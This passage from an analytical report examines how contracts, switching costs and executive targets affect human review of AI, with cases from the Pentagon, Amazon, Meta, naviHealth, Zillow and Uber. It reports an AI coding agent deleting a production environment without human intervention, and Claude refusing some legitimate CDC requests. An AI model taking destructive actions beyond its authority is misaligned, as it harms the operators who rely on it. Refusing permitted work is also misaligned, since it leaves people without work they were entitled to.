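A better contract could fix this. If the company deducted $8 from the vendor's pay for each wrong answer, the vendor would expect to make money only on cases with less than a 12.5% chance of error. The company would recover that $8, so its own cut-off would also be 12.5%. In general, the deduction should equal the fee multiplied by the loss per error and divided by the cost of using a person. Sweeney proposes a similar contract that covers the vendor's costs but ties part of its payment to agreed results. However, someone has to find the errors,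 and customers who give up may never report them.

Who pays for the agent's mistakes matters much more than the pricing model. If customers bear $30 of the $40 loss from a mistake, a company paying the $1 fee will let the agent answer until its chance of error reaches 40%. That cut-off is 30 percentage points higher than it would be if the company bore the whole loss, whereas switching from a flat licence to the fee moved it by only 2.5 points.

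### Why can an AI supplier be hard to leave?

Swapping one model for another can be as simple as changing a setting, but much of what surrounds the model is harder to transfer. Prompts written for one model may work less well with another. Engineers may need to rebuild an agent's connections to the company's databases and other software, and the permissions that determine what it can read or change. Staff have to learn where the new model tends to fail.

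A company also needs its evaluation set, a collection of test cases with known answers, to measure how often the new model is wrong. If the old supplier holds those tests, the company may struggle to judge a replacement. Even if the company owns them, it can infer little about the new agent's error rate from the old agent's record. The refund company from earlier, which needed 186 audited cases without an error before it could remove its reviewer, would have to start counting again. A company that switches easily could therefore grant autonomy too early by giving the new agent all the authority the old one had earned.

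In *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, the entrepreneur Messer (2026) compares AI suppliers to the database company Oracle. Oracle's customers wrote decades of business rules in PL/SQL, a programming language that other databases could not run, so leaving Oracle meant rewriting all that code. Messer thinks AI companies are trying to create the same kind of dependence.

Buyers seem aware of the risk. The technology news site VentureBeat surveyed 107 enterprises about the platforms they use to run and coordinate agents (Plumb, 2026, *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*). Of these, 85% used at least two platforms and 64% used three. About two-thirds planned to change platforms within a year, although they rated their current ones 4.17 out of 5 on average. When choosing a platform, 23% named lock-in as a main concern, while 37% named limits on security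 and permissions.

A chart in Messer's article shows the share of enterprises running three or more families of AI models rising from 68% to 81%. The caption credits Messer but doesn't name whoever ran the survey, so VentureBeat's figures are easier to judge. Neither survey proves that buyers can leave, because a company that uses one platform for customer service, another for coding and a third for finance might be locked in to all three. Companies can also easily announce plans to switch without following through.

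The VentureBeat survey shows little sign that buyers are rushing to remove controls. Respondents most often said they were investing most in monitoring and debugging agents (31%) or in enforcing security and permissions (30%). Only 2% said that more than three-quarters of their systems were advanced and largely autonomous. But 21% relied on reading logs afterwards to control agents' spending and had no way to stop an agent in real time. Under a usage-based contract, those agents have the authority to run up a bill before anyone can step in.

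AI may also make suppliers easier to leave. *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in* (Sobrado, 2026) argues that AI can now do the tedious work of migration, which lets customers bargain harder. The argument is most convincing for code, because engineers can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. AI helps less with deciding what a new agent should be allowed to do.

### How the Pentagon stopped using Claude

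The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had to drop an AI supplier at short notice. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Negotiations over limits on Claude's use then broke down, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

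Civilian agencies stopped using Claude quickly. The GSA suspended access and the Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of the order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", after announcing that it would disable Claude. Many civilian employees had access through the cheap GSA deal, but after six months their agencies could evidently still give Claude up. They were obeying a presidential order, though, so leaving quickly doesn't mean they lost nothing useful.

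The Pentagon needed much longer. An official had told Axios that leaving would require "an orderly replacement" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026), and in March the department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In the meantime, the military reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). The order had allowed for such a delay by giving the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out.

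Emil Michael, the official in charge, said the department had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic by 10 September, just after the 180 days ran out (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems.

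The whole process took about seven months, so switching costs delayed the Pentagon's move but did not prevent it. The Pentagon also had advantages an ordinary company would lack, because rival suppliers were eager for its business and Anthropic offered to help with the handover. Smaller contractors also moved quickly. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites an investor who said ten companies in his fund's portfolio were already replacing Claude for defence work within about a week.

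Palantir's Maven Smart System, military software that had included Claude, changed models months before the rest of the classified work was finished. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He also said that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so he had an interest in making the change sound easy. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster, but neither preference nor speed measures how often the new models are wrong.

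Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The Pentagon's general AI portal now offers Grok and ChatGPT alongside Google's Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that generals have also been calling small defence AI companies.

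### A supplier that wanted less autonomy

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

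Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because of reliability. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that such weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough to run them. In this report's terms, he was arguing that this autonomy would be premature.

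Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits, so they worked only if the Pentagon complied. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The limits could still matter, because an official would have had to break a contract to give Claude more authority.

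The government's supporters object to a private company having this kind of influence at all. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which backed the government in court, argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems and also keep a veto over lawful operations. A supplier's limits can also hinder legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix the problem.

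An "any lawful use" clause leaves the military free to give an AI system more authority, but doesn't require it to. Sankar insists that AI is not choosing targets. But he also says that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. That person would have about 14 seconds to check each strike. Other people may check the plan later, but a contract that requires human approval wouldn't guarantee careful review at this pace.

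The legal dispute is unresolved. Hegseth had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which barred it from certain military work. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority worried that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation. The San Francisco court found that Anthropic can't switch off a deployed model, which partly addresses this worry, but a model could still refuse a request, as Claude did at the disease-control agency.

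On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Do sellers' own commitments lead them to sell unreliable agents?

AI sellers have spending commitments too. In October 2026, The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* added up the future spending promised by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. These companies will need a lot of revenue to cover it.

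A company that must pay for a data centre whether or not anyone uses it gains from almost any extra use. An agent that works for hours without stopping can use more computing power than one that waits for a person to approve each step, so these companies have a reason to promote autonomy. Doing so need not be an example of the sunk-cost fallacy, because extra revenue is worth having however much they have already promised to spend.

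There is no good evidence that this pressure has brought less reliable agents to market. A researcher could test this by comparing the error rates of agents from sellers with large and small commitments, or by looking for a seller that lowered its release standards as its finances worsened. Rapid releases would be weak evidence, because competition could also explain them and the newer agents might be more reliable. Sellers also have a commercial reason to be careful. If two-thirds of buyers really are ready to change platforms within a year, a seller whose agent makes expensive mistakes could lose revenue it needs.

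Anthropic has sometimes put caution ahead of sales. In April 2026 it released its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit software flaws. These organisations were to use it to secure important software, and Anthropic put substantial resources into that work without charging its national security customers for them. However, Anthropic was worried about misuse by hackers rather than mistakes by an unsupervised agent. The delay was also short, as Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

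Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits for the Pentagon is better evidence on autonomy. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million, and it says the supply-chain designation has since cost it billions of dollars in business. But one seller's restraint may not limit autonomy if its customers can buy elsewhere. At a meeting three days before the ban, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised the same concerns.

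## Do executive targets lead staff to let AI act unchecked?

Executive targets lead staff to use AI more, and some staff run it on pointless work to raise their numbers. There is much less evidence that usage targets lead staff to let AI act unchecked. At Amazon, an AI agent reportedly caused a 13-hour interruption while the company was pressing engineers to use it, but nothing published connects the target to the decision to let the agent act. Targets for how closely staff agree with a system are more dangerous, because a reviewer who overrules the system risks missing the target. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth set such a target for staff who managed patients' rehabilitation, though the company denies that it determined anyone's care.

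### Amazon's target and the Cost Explorer interruption

Amazon launched Kiro, an AI agent that writes and changes code, in July 2025 and then pushed its own staff to use it. Leaders set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation.

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud customers what they are spending, went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026)). Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had used the AI agent Kiro to make some changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Stack, a technology news site, a senior employee said the engineers had let the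 agent fix a problem "without intervention". The employee called this and another recent outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon publicly disputed this account in February 2026. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon also denied that the second outage happened. It told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before acting by default, but that the engineer's account had broader permissions than expected.

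Both versions of events could be largely true. An agent working through an engineer's account can usually do whatever that account allows, so an overly broad role gives the agent more authority even if nobody meant to grant it. Amazon called this "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but access controls are a large part of what determines an agent's autonomy.

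The most important unknown is whether Kiro requested approval before the deletion. If it did and the engineer approved, a person could have stopped the deletion and human review failed. If the engineer had turned off approval requests, Kiro made the deletion without human review. The senior employee's remark suggests the second, but Amazon's statements don't settle the question.

Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. That suggests it now thinks review there is worth the cost, which is plausible. Suppose a colleague's check costs $20 and catches half of all errors. If a bad change to a live system costs $100,000, the check pays for itself when more than one change in 2,500 is bad. If the loss is only $5,000, which may be more realistic for Cost Explorer, more than one change in 125 must be bad. The Stack noted that Amazon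 had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

None of the accounts claims that the engineers were trying to meet the target when they let Kiro act alone. An engineer who uses Kiro once a week and approves every step still counts as a weekly user, so the target gave them no need to do so. The engineers may have wanted to fix the problem quickly, or trusted the tool because it had worked before.

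The target could still have made the interruption more likely by getting engineers to use Kiro more often. Suppose one session in 10,000 goes badly wrong because a role is too broad. If use rises from 2,000 sessions a week to 16,000, the company should expect eight of these failures every five weeks instead of one, even though no single session has more authority than before. Amazon could check its own records for a stronger effect. If teams under more pressure to use Kiro also switched off its approval requests more often, the target probably weakened human review.

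### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. In the worst, on 5 March, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's infrastructure, then used a regular weekly meeting to examine the failures (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

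A briefing note for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that someone had deleted this reference before the meeting. According to CNBC, Treadwell also wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and would add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the store. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, relays the Financial Times's claim that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

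Amazon denies introducing that rule. It says that the meeting was routine, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident that did involve AI, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Some of this disagreement may come from the wording. A change can be "AI-assisted" without containing any AI-written code, as when an engineer asks an agent what to do and then does it by hand. But wording doesn't easily explain why one account describes a pattern of AI-assisted incidents and the other only one incident. The deletion doesn't show who is right, because the author could have been correcting an exaggeration or hiding an embarrassing finding. The second possibility deserves some weight, since software project managers admit to slanting their reports to sound optimistic, and Amazon's leaders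 had publicly committed to AI.

By Amazon's account, the agent in the March incident had no authority, because an engineer made the change. But the engineer's formal right to decide didn't help much, because the agent's advice determined what happened. Usage targets could plausibly encourage this kind of failure by teaching staff to ask an agent for things they would once have looked up or worked out themselves. There is no public evidence that this engineer was thinking about a target.

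If the reported sign-off rule existed, Amazon was pressing engineers to use AI while tightening human review. A company can do both, but senior engineers would need time to read the extra changes, and Amazon was cutting its corporate staff.

### Using more tokens for no reason

One well-documented effect of usage targets is that people waste AI to meet them. In early 2026, Amazon began ranking staff by their token use. By May, some were using MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating AI agents, to automate unnecessary tasks and climb the rankings, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Amazon told employees that the figures would not affect their performance reviews, but one employee said "Managers are looking at it" and that the tracking "creates perverse incentives".

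At Meta, an employee built a ranking of token use called "Claudeonomics". It covered about 85,000 people and listed the 250 heaviest users. All 85,000 together used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely calculates that this would cost $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, or roughly $10,600 per employee, although Meta probably pays much less. Engineers told him that the top-ranked people were producing throwaway work.

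The ranking was taken down soon after The Information, a technology news site, revealed it, but Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had defended heavy spending on tokens. He said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his own salary on them and was five to ten times as productive (Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*). One experienced engineer suspected that Meta wanted the extra use because records of engineers working with AI could help train its next coding model.

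Gergely also describes what people do to raise their recorded AI use. An engineer at Microsoft asks AI questions that the documentation already answers, has it build prototypes of features nobody plans to release, and gives it tasks the engineer could do faster by hand. The engineer was fairly new and feared looking like someone who "uses too little AI". Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend, recently $100 on one coding tool and $70 on another. Some engineers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average.

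Most of this increases token use without giving AI more authority. A prototype that is discarded immediately has no effect on customers, however many tokens it used. An agent that answers a question about documentation has no authority to change anything. The company loses money and its engineers lose time, but not because anyone removed a reviewer.

Ranking engineers by token use rewards unattended work more than a weekly-use target does. Suppose an agent takes 10 seconds per step and a person takes another 50 seconds to check it. In an eight-hour day, the agent completes 480 steps if the person checks each one and 2,880 if nobody does. If every step uses the same number of tokens, an engineer who stops checking scores six times as high as one who checks every step. A weekly-use target would give both engineers the same credit.

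Whether this matters depends on what the agent can access. Amazon's MeshClaw agents can trigger code deployments, so one left running to run up token usage could do real damage. The employees who spoke to the Financial Times described unnecessary tasks rather than damaging ones. An engineer could avoid most of the danger by using the tokens in a test environment, which would waste only money.

The best evidence that token targets cause harmful errors comes from a developer at Meta. This person told Gergely that careless use of AI-generated code seemed to have caused some outages, and that the developer responsible for one of them appeared to care more about producing a lot of code than about its quality. We would expect a usage target to weaken human review in this way. But this is one anonymous person's impression of a colleague's motives, and careless engineers also caused outages long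 before companies tracked token use.

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, still measures AI use but renamed its token leaderboard a "usage dashboard" so that people would stop competing to top it. Its head of engineering asks the heaviest users what they are building. If an engineer's spending jumps within a day, Shopify cuts off their access until they confirm that the jump was deliberate. This has caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in Shopify's infrastructure. The cut-off limits how much an agent can do before a person notices, whereas taking down a ranking, as Meta did, only removes a reason to use more AI.

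### Pressure on chief executives

Executives who set these targets are often under pressure themselves. In 2025 the Harris Poll surveyed more than 500 chief executives for Dataiku, a company that sells AI software, and 74% said they could lose their jobs within two years if they failed to deliver measurable gains from AI. IBM, which also sells AI, surveyed 2,000 chief executives that year, and 64% said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value.

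Both companies benefit if executives believe that everyone else is rushing to buy AI, so their figures may overstate the pressure. The questions were about investment and business results, and an executive can seek both while still having people review the AI's work. The IBM result fits competition better than sunk costs, because these executives were worried about rivals rather than money they had already spent. An executive who feared for their job might set a target for AI use because they can easily count use long before they can measure a gain in profit.

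### Measuring staff by agreement with an algorithm

Other targets measure whether staff agree with a system, and these affect human review directly. The best-documented example comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. A patient leaving hospital may need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home, and the insurer decides how long to pay for it.

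naviHealth manages this care for UnitedHealth and other insurers. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of 6 million earlier patients and predicts how long the stay will last. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, gathers the patient's records and can approve more days but can't refuse them. If the case manager doubts that the patient still qualifies, a physician called a medical director decides. On paper, then, a person has to make every refusal.

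In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported, in articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, that naviHealth's internal targets worked against this arrangement. In 2022, naviHealth told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The target applied to each case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm projected 100 days in total for ten patients, their combined stays could reach just under 101 days.

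A small group of patients can easily exceed such a narrow margin. One case manager had 27 patients, and the algorithm projected a stay of 17 days for one of them. If 17 days were the average, the group's projected total would be 459 days, and a 1% margin would allow fewer than five extra days for the whole group. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other care providers, told the Senate about a patient whom the algorithm projected to leave after 13.2 days but who needed intravenous medicine for another 16. One such patient would use more than three times the margin, and the other 26 would have to leave a combined total of about 11 days early to compensate.

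The target would be unreasonable even if the algorithm were unbiased. Suppose the 27 patients need 17 days on average, exactly as predicted, but individual needs vary with a standard deviation of eight days. The standard deviation of the total is 8 × √27, or about 42 days, nine times the margin. A case manager who let everyone stay exactly as long as they needed would miss the target about 46% of the time by chance. A manager with 400 patients would still miss it about 34% of the time. The only reliable way to meet the target would be to make some patients leave before they were ready.

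The 2023 target also counted "short stays", which include patients who go back to hospital soon after arriving. A patient who was due to stay 17 days but returned to hospital after five would give the case manager 12 spare days. The target is therefore a poor measure of good care, though the spare days might also have let a conscientious case manager keep another patient longer.

### Did the target change what happened to patients?

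Former employees told STAT that the target mattered a great deal. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including length of stay, and for filing documents late. Others said that supervisors questioned employees who repeatedly asked for longer stays and suggested they needed retraining. A training document covered how case managers should answer a nurse who thought a patient could not safely leave. They were to explain that the algorithm compared the patient with similar people and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

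The physicians who were supposed to be the safeguard may not always have worked as one. When case managers complained in 2021 that a physician kept refusing care they had recommended, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". In a 2019 case, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, a medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days to argue that an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder no longer qualified for care. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, a decision a judge later called "at best, speculative".

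UnitedHealth says naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave staff incentives to do so. It told STAT that the 1% target was one of several measures, that supervisors did not judge anyone by it alone, and that nobody applied it to individual patients. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group maintains that only medical directors deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. It describes the algorithm as a tool for planning discharges, for example by arranging home care in time, and for helping decide when to review a case.

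Some evidence supports the company. One internal presentation shows that case managers met the 1% target early in 2023 but drifted above it in the summer, so they evidently could keep patients longer than the algorithm projected. Some former employees also found the algorithm useful and objected only to how managers applied it. Patients often prefer to go home, and nursing homes have their own financial reason to keep them too long.

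But the company's defence mostly concerns who makes the final decision, and a target can weaken human review without changing who decides. If case managers are afraid to ask for more days, the physician may never hear the reasons for a longer stay and may review a file that already leans towards discharge. naviHealth employs about 122 medical directors and 1,500 case managers for patients already in nursing homes, so each physician depends on the work of many case managers.

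A target for agreeing with an algorithm also makes the algorithm look more accurate than it is. If staff discharge patients on the predicted day to meet the target, the prediction will look correct in the records. If naviHealth then adds those stays to its database, the algorithm could predict shorter stays in future. To find out how often nH Predict is wrong, an organisation would have to let some case managers ignore it and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other patients. naviHealth could not point STAT to any peer-reviewed study testing the algorithm's predictions against patients' outcomes.

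Nobody has measured nH Predict's error rate. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the 90% critics often cite comes from a lawsuit and is the share of appealed refusals that were overturned. The same lawsuit estimates that only 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, 0.18% of refusals were overturned on appeal and 0.02% were upheld. These outcomes provide almost no information about the other 99.8%, partly because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

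UnitedHealth's rising refusal rate is better evidence of a change. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026) cites Senate figures showing that the company refused 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that refusals for nursing homes accelerated once naviHealth began managing the requests. It also found that a UnitedHealthcare committee had approved an automated model after learning that it sped up reviews and increased refusals.

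However, the 1% target can't have caused that rise, because naviHealth introduced it in 2023. The Senate figures also cover prior authorisation, which decides whether a patient can enter a facility, while the target concerned how long patients stayed. UnitedHealth says its physicians never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorisation, and that case managers stopped using it for those reviews in May 2023. The figures therefore support the view that UnitedHealth was getting stricter, but they don't measure the target's effect.

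### Was it the purchase price or the savings?

UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion, and former employees said they lost much of their discretion afterwards. The sunk-cost account predicts this. But naviHealth had already been sold for $1.3 billion in 2018, and employees remembered the years between the two sales as more relaxed. UnitedHealth also brought in new managers and standardised training.

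Future savings explain the change more simply. Executives from UnitedHealth's health services division reported in 2022 that naviHealth cut the cost of an episode of care by more than 20% on average, and STAT estimated that UnitedHealth saved several hundred million dollars a year. Savings that large would be a strong reason to follow the algorithm even if naviHealth had cost UnitedHealth nothing. Patients bore much of the cost of mistakes. The family of one woman, Dolores Millam, faced a bill of almost $40,000 until a judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to pay for her stay. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare in July that insurers had looked for ways to refuse a growing share of this expensive care.

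Savings already counted in the budget may also have contributed. If UnitedHealth justified the purchase with a forecast of shorter stays, managers would have had a reason to hold staff to the algorithm's dates. Documents from a lawsuit may eventually show whether the company justified it that way.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken's estate and other patients sued UnitedHealthcare in November 2023. They allege that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of physicians to decide claims, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the algorithm's recommendations. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

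In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two claims based on the insurance contract continue. UnitedHealthcare's policy documents say that clinical staff and physicians make decisions about care, so the court has to consider whether the company kept that promise, without having to decide whether each patient deserved more treatment. The patients argue that they overpaid for a kind of review they did not get. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add another defence, based on the rates it files with regulators. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) called the request far too late.

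In its *Order* (2026) of 9 March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the patients access to much of the evidence they wanted. UnitedHealth must hand over records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined case managers and medical directors from November 2017 onwards. These should show whether the consequences of disagreeing with the algorithm changed after UnitedHealth began using it in July 2019. The company must also produce documents about any savings it expected from buying naviHealth to manage this kind of care.

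No court has decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgment. The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone in the same position. Elkins (2026) expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*. UnitedHealth has changed naviHealth's name to Home & Community Care, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Since 2024, Medicare's rules have required insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and barred them from refusing care based on an algorithm that ignores those circumstances.

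### Zillow's volume targets

A target can also make managers override an algorithm instead of deferring to it. Zillow, the American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought, repaired and resold homes. An algorithm estimated each home's value, and human analysts helped set the offers. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, and it wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million.

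The Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow had fallen behind its targets for buying homes and had raised its offers above what both the algorithm and the analysts suggested. If so, executives gave too little weight to both the algorithm and their own experts in those purchases. Zillow's failure is still often attributed to too much trust in the algorithm, a view its chief executive, Rich Barton, partly encouraged by blaming the difficulty of forecasting house prices.

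An example shows why bidding more to reach a volume target is costly. Suppose 100 homes are each worth $400,000, and the algorithm overestimates half of them by $20,000 and underestimates the rest by the same amount. Owners know what their homes are worth and refuse anything less. If Zillow offers the algorithm's estimate, it buys the 50 homes it overvalued and loses $1 million before fees. If it adds $20,000 to every offer, it buys all 100. It breaks even on the homes the algorithm undervalued but loses $40,000 on each of the others, or $2 million. Raising its offers to meet the target doubles both purchases and losses, although the algorithm is no less accurate.

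Bad forecasts and high targets therefore made each other worse, and the public figures don't show how much of the $304 million each caused. Requiring a person to approve every offer would not have solved the problem of high targets, because the people who could approve offers were the ones raising those offers.

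## Did deadlines and sunk billions put driverless cars on the road too soon?

Pressure to show progress probably made Uber's testing more dangerous in 2018, and ambitious revenue targets pushed Cruise to expand quickly in 2023. There is little evidence that either company took risks because of money it had already spent. Waymo also spent billions but expanded more slowly, and General Motors (GM) gave up on Cruise despite losses of more than $10 billion. Regulation and the power to stop a release seem to explain more than sunk costs do, though four companies are too few to be sure.

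### How Uber weakened its own safeguards

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. One employee, known as an operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if the car made a mistake.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reports in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Uber then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more test cars. Uber supplied a tablet to make the recording easier. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a second chance to spot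 danger.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its software switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each new label wiped the record of where she had been, so the software couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait a second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the crash, and Uber's design did not let it brake hard just to soften an impact. The car sounded an alert and planned to slow gently with 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When a British research centre recreated the crash,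 a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Besides giving the car too much authority, Uber therefore made the mistake of relying most on human review when a person had the least time to act. The car could steer, accelerate and change lanes without anyone's approval, but only the operator could brake hard during the first second of an emergency or once a crash was unavoidable. Uber had also just cut the crew from two people to one.

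The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash, since an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But it also blamed Uber, because people are known to be very bad at watching for rare failures in an automated system. Uber rarely checked the recordings from the cameras facing its operators, but it still caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. The self-driving unit had no safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, with no experience in safety management.

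Uber probably removed the second person from its test cars too soon. The New York Times reported, according to 12News, that the cars had trouble going 13 miles without a driver intervening. The test route in Tempe was 11.2 miles long, so a car at that rate would need help almost once a lap. Waymo reported about 5,600 miles between interventions in California, although on different roads.

Suppose a second operator costs $30 an hour, the car averages 20 miles an hour, and we value preventing a death at $10 million. The second operator then costs $1.50 a mile and is worth paying if they prevent at least one death every 6.7 million miles. At 13 miles per intervention, a car would need help about 500,000 times over that distance. A second operator would probably prevent at least one death, or several serious injuries, in that many interventions.

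### Did Uber's managers fear cancellation?

In a 2018 Business Insider investigation, seven current and former employees said the unit's leaders feared that Dara Khosrowshahi, who had become Uber's chief executive in 2017, would cancel the project. The leaders planned to take him on a demonstration ride around April 2018 and wanted it to go smoothly. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) adds that Uber had planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December.

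In November 2017, Uber's product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to make emergency manoeuvres. They argued that sudden moves could cause accidents, and Uber told the NTSB that it had worried about false alarms. But Matousek and Bort, in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, report that employees and internal documents partly attributed the decision to a wish to impress Khosrowshahi. Both motives could be real, because a car that doesn't brake or swerve for false alarms is also more comfortable to ride in.

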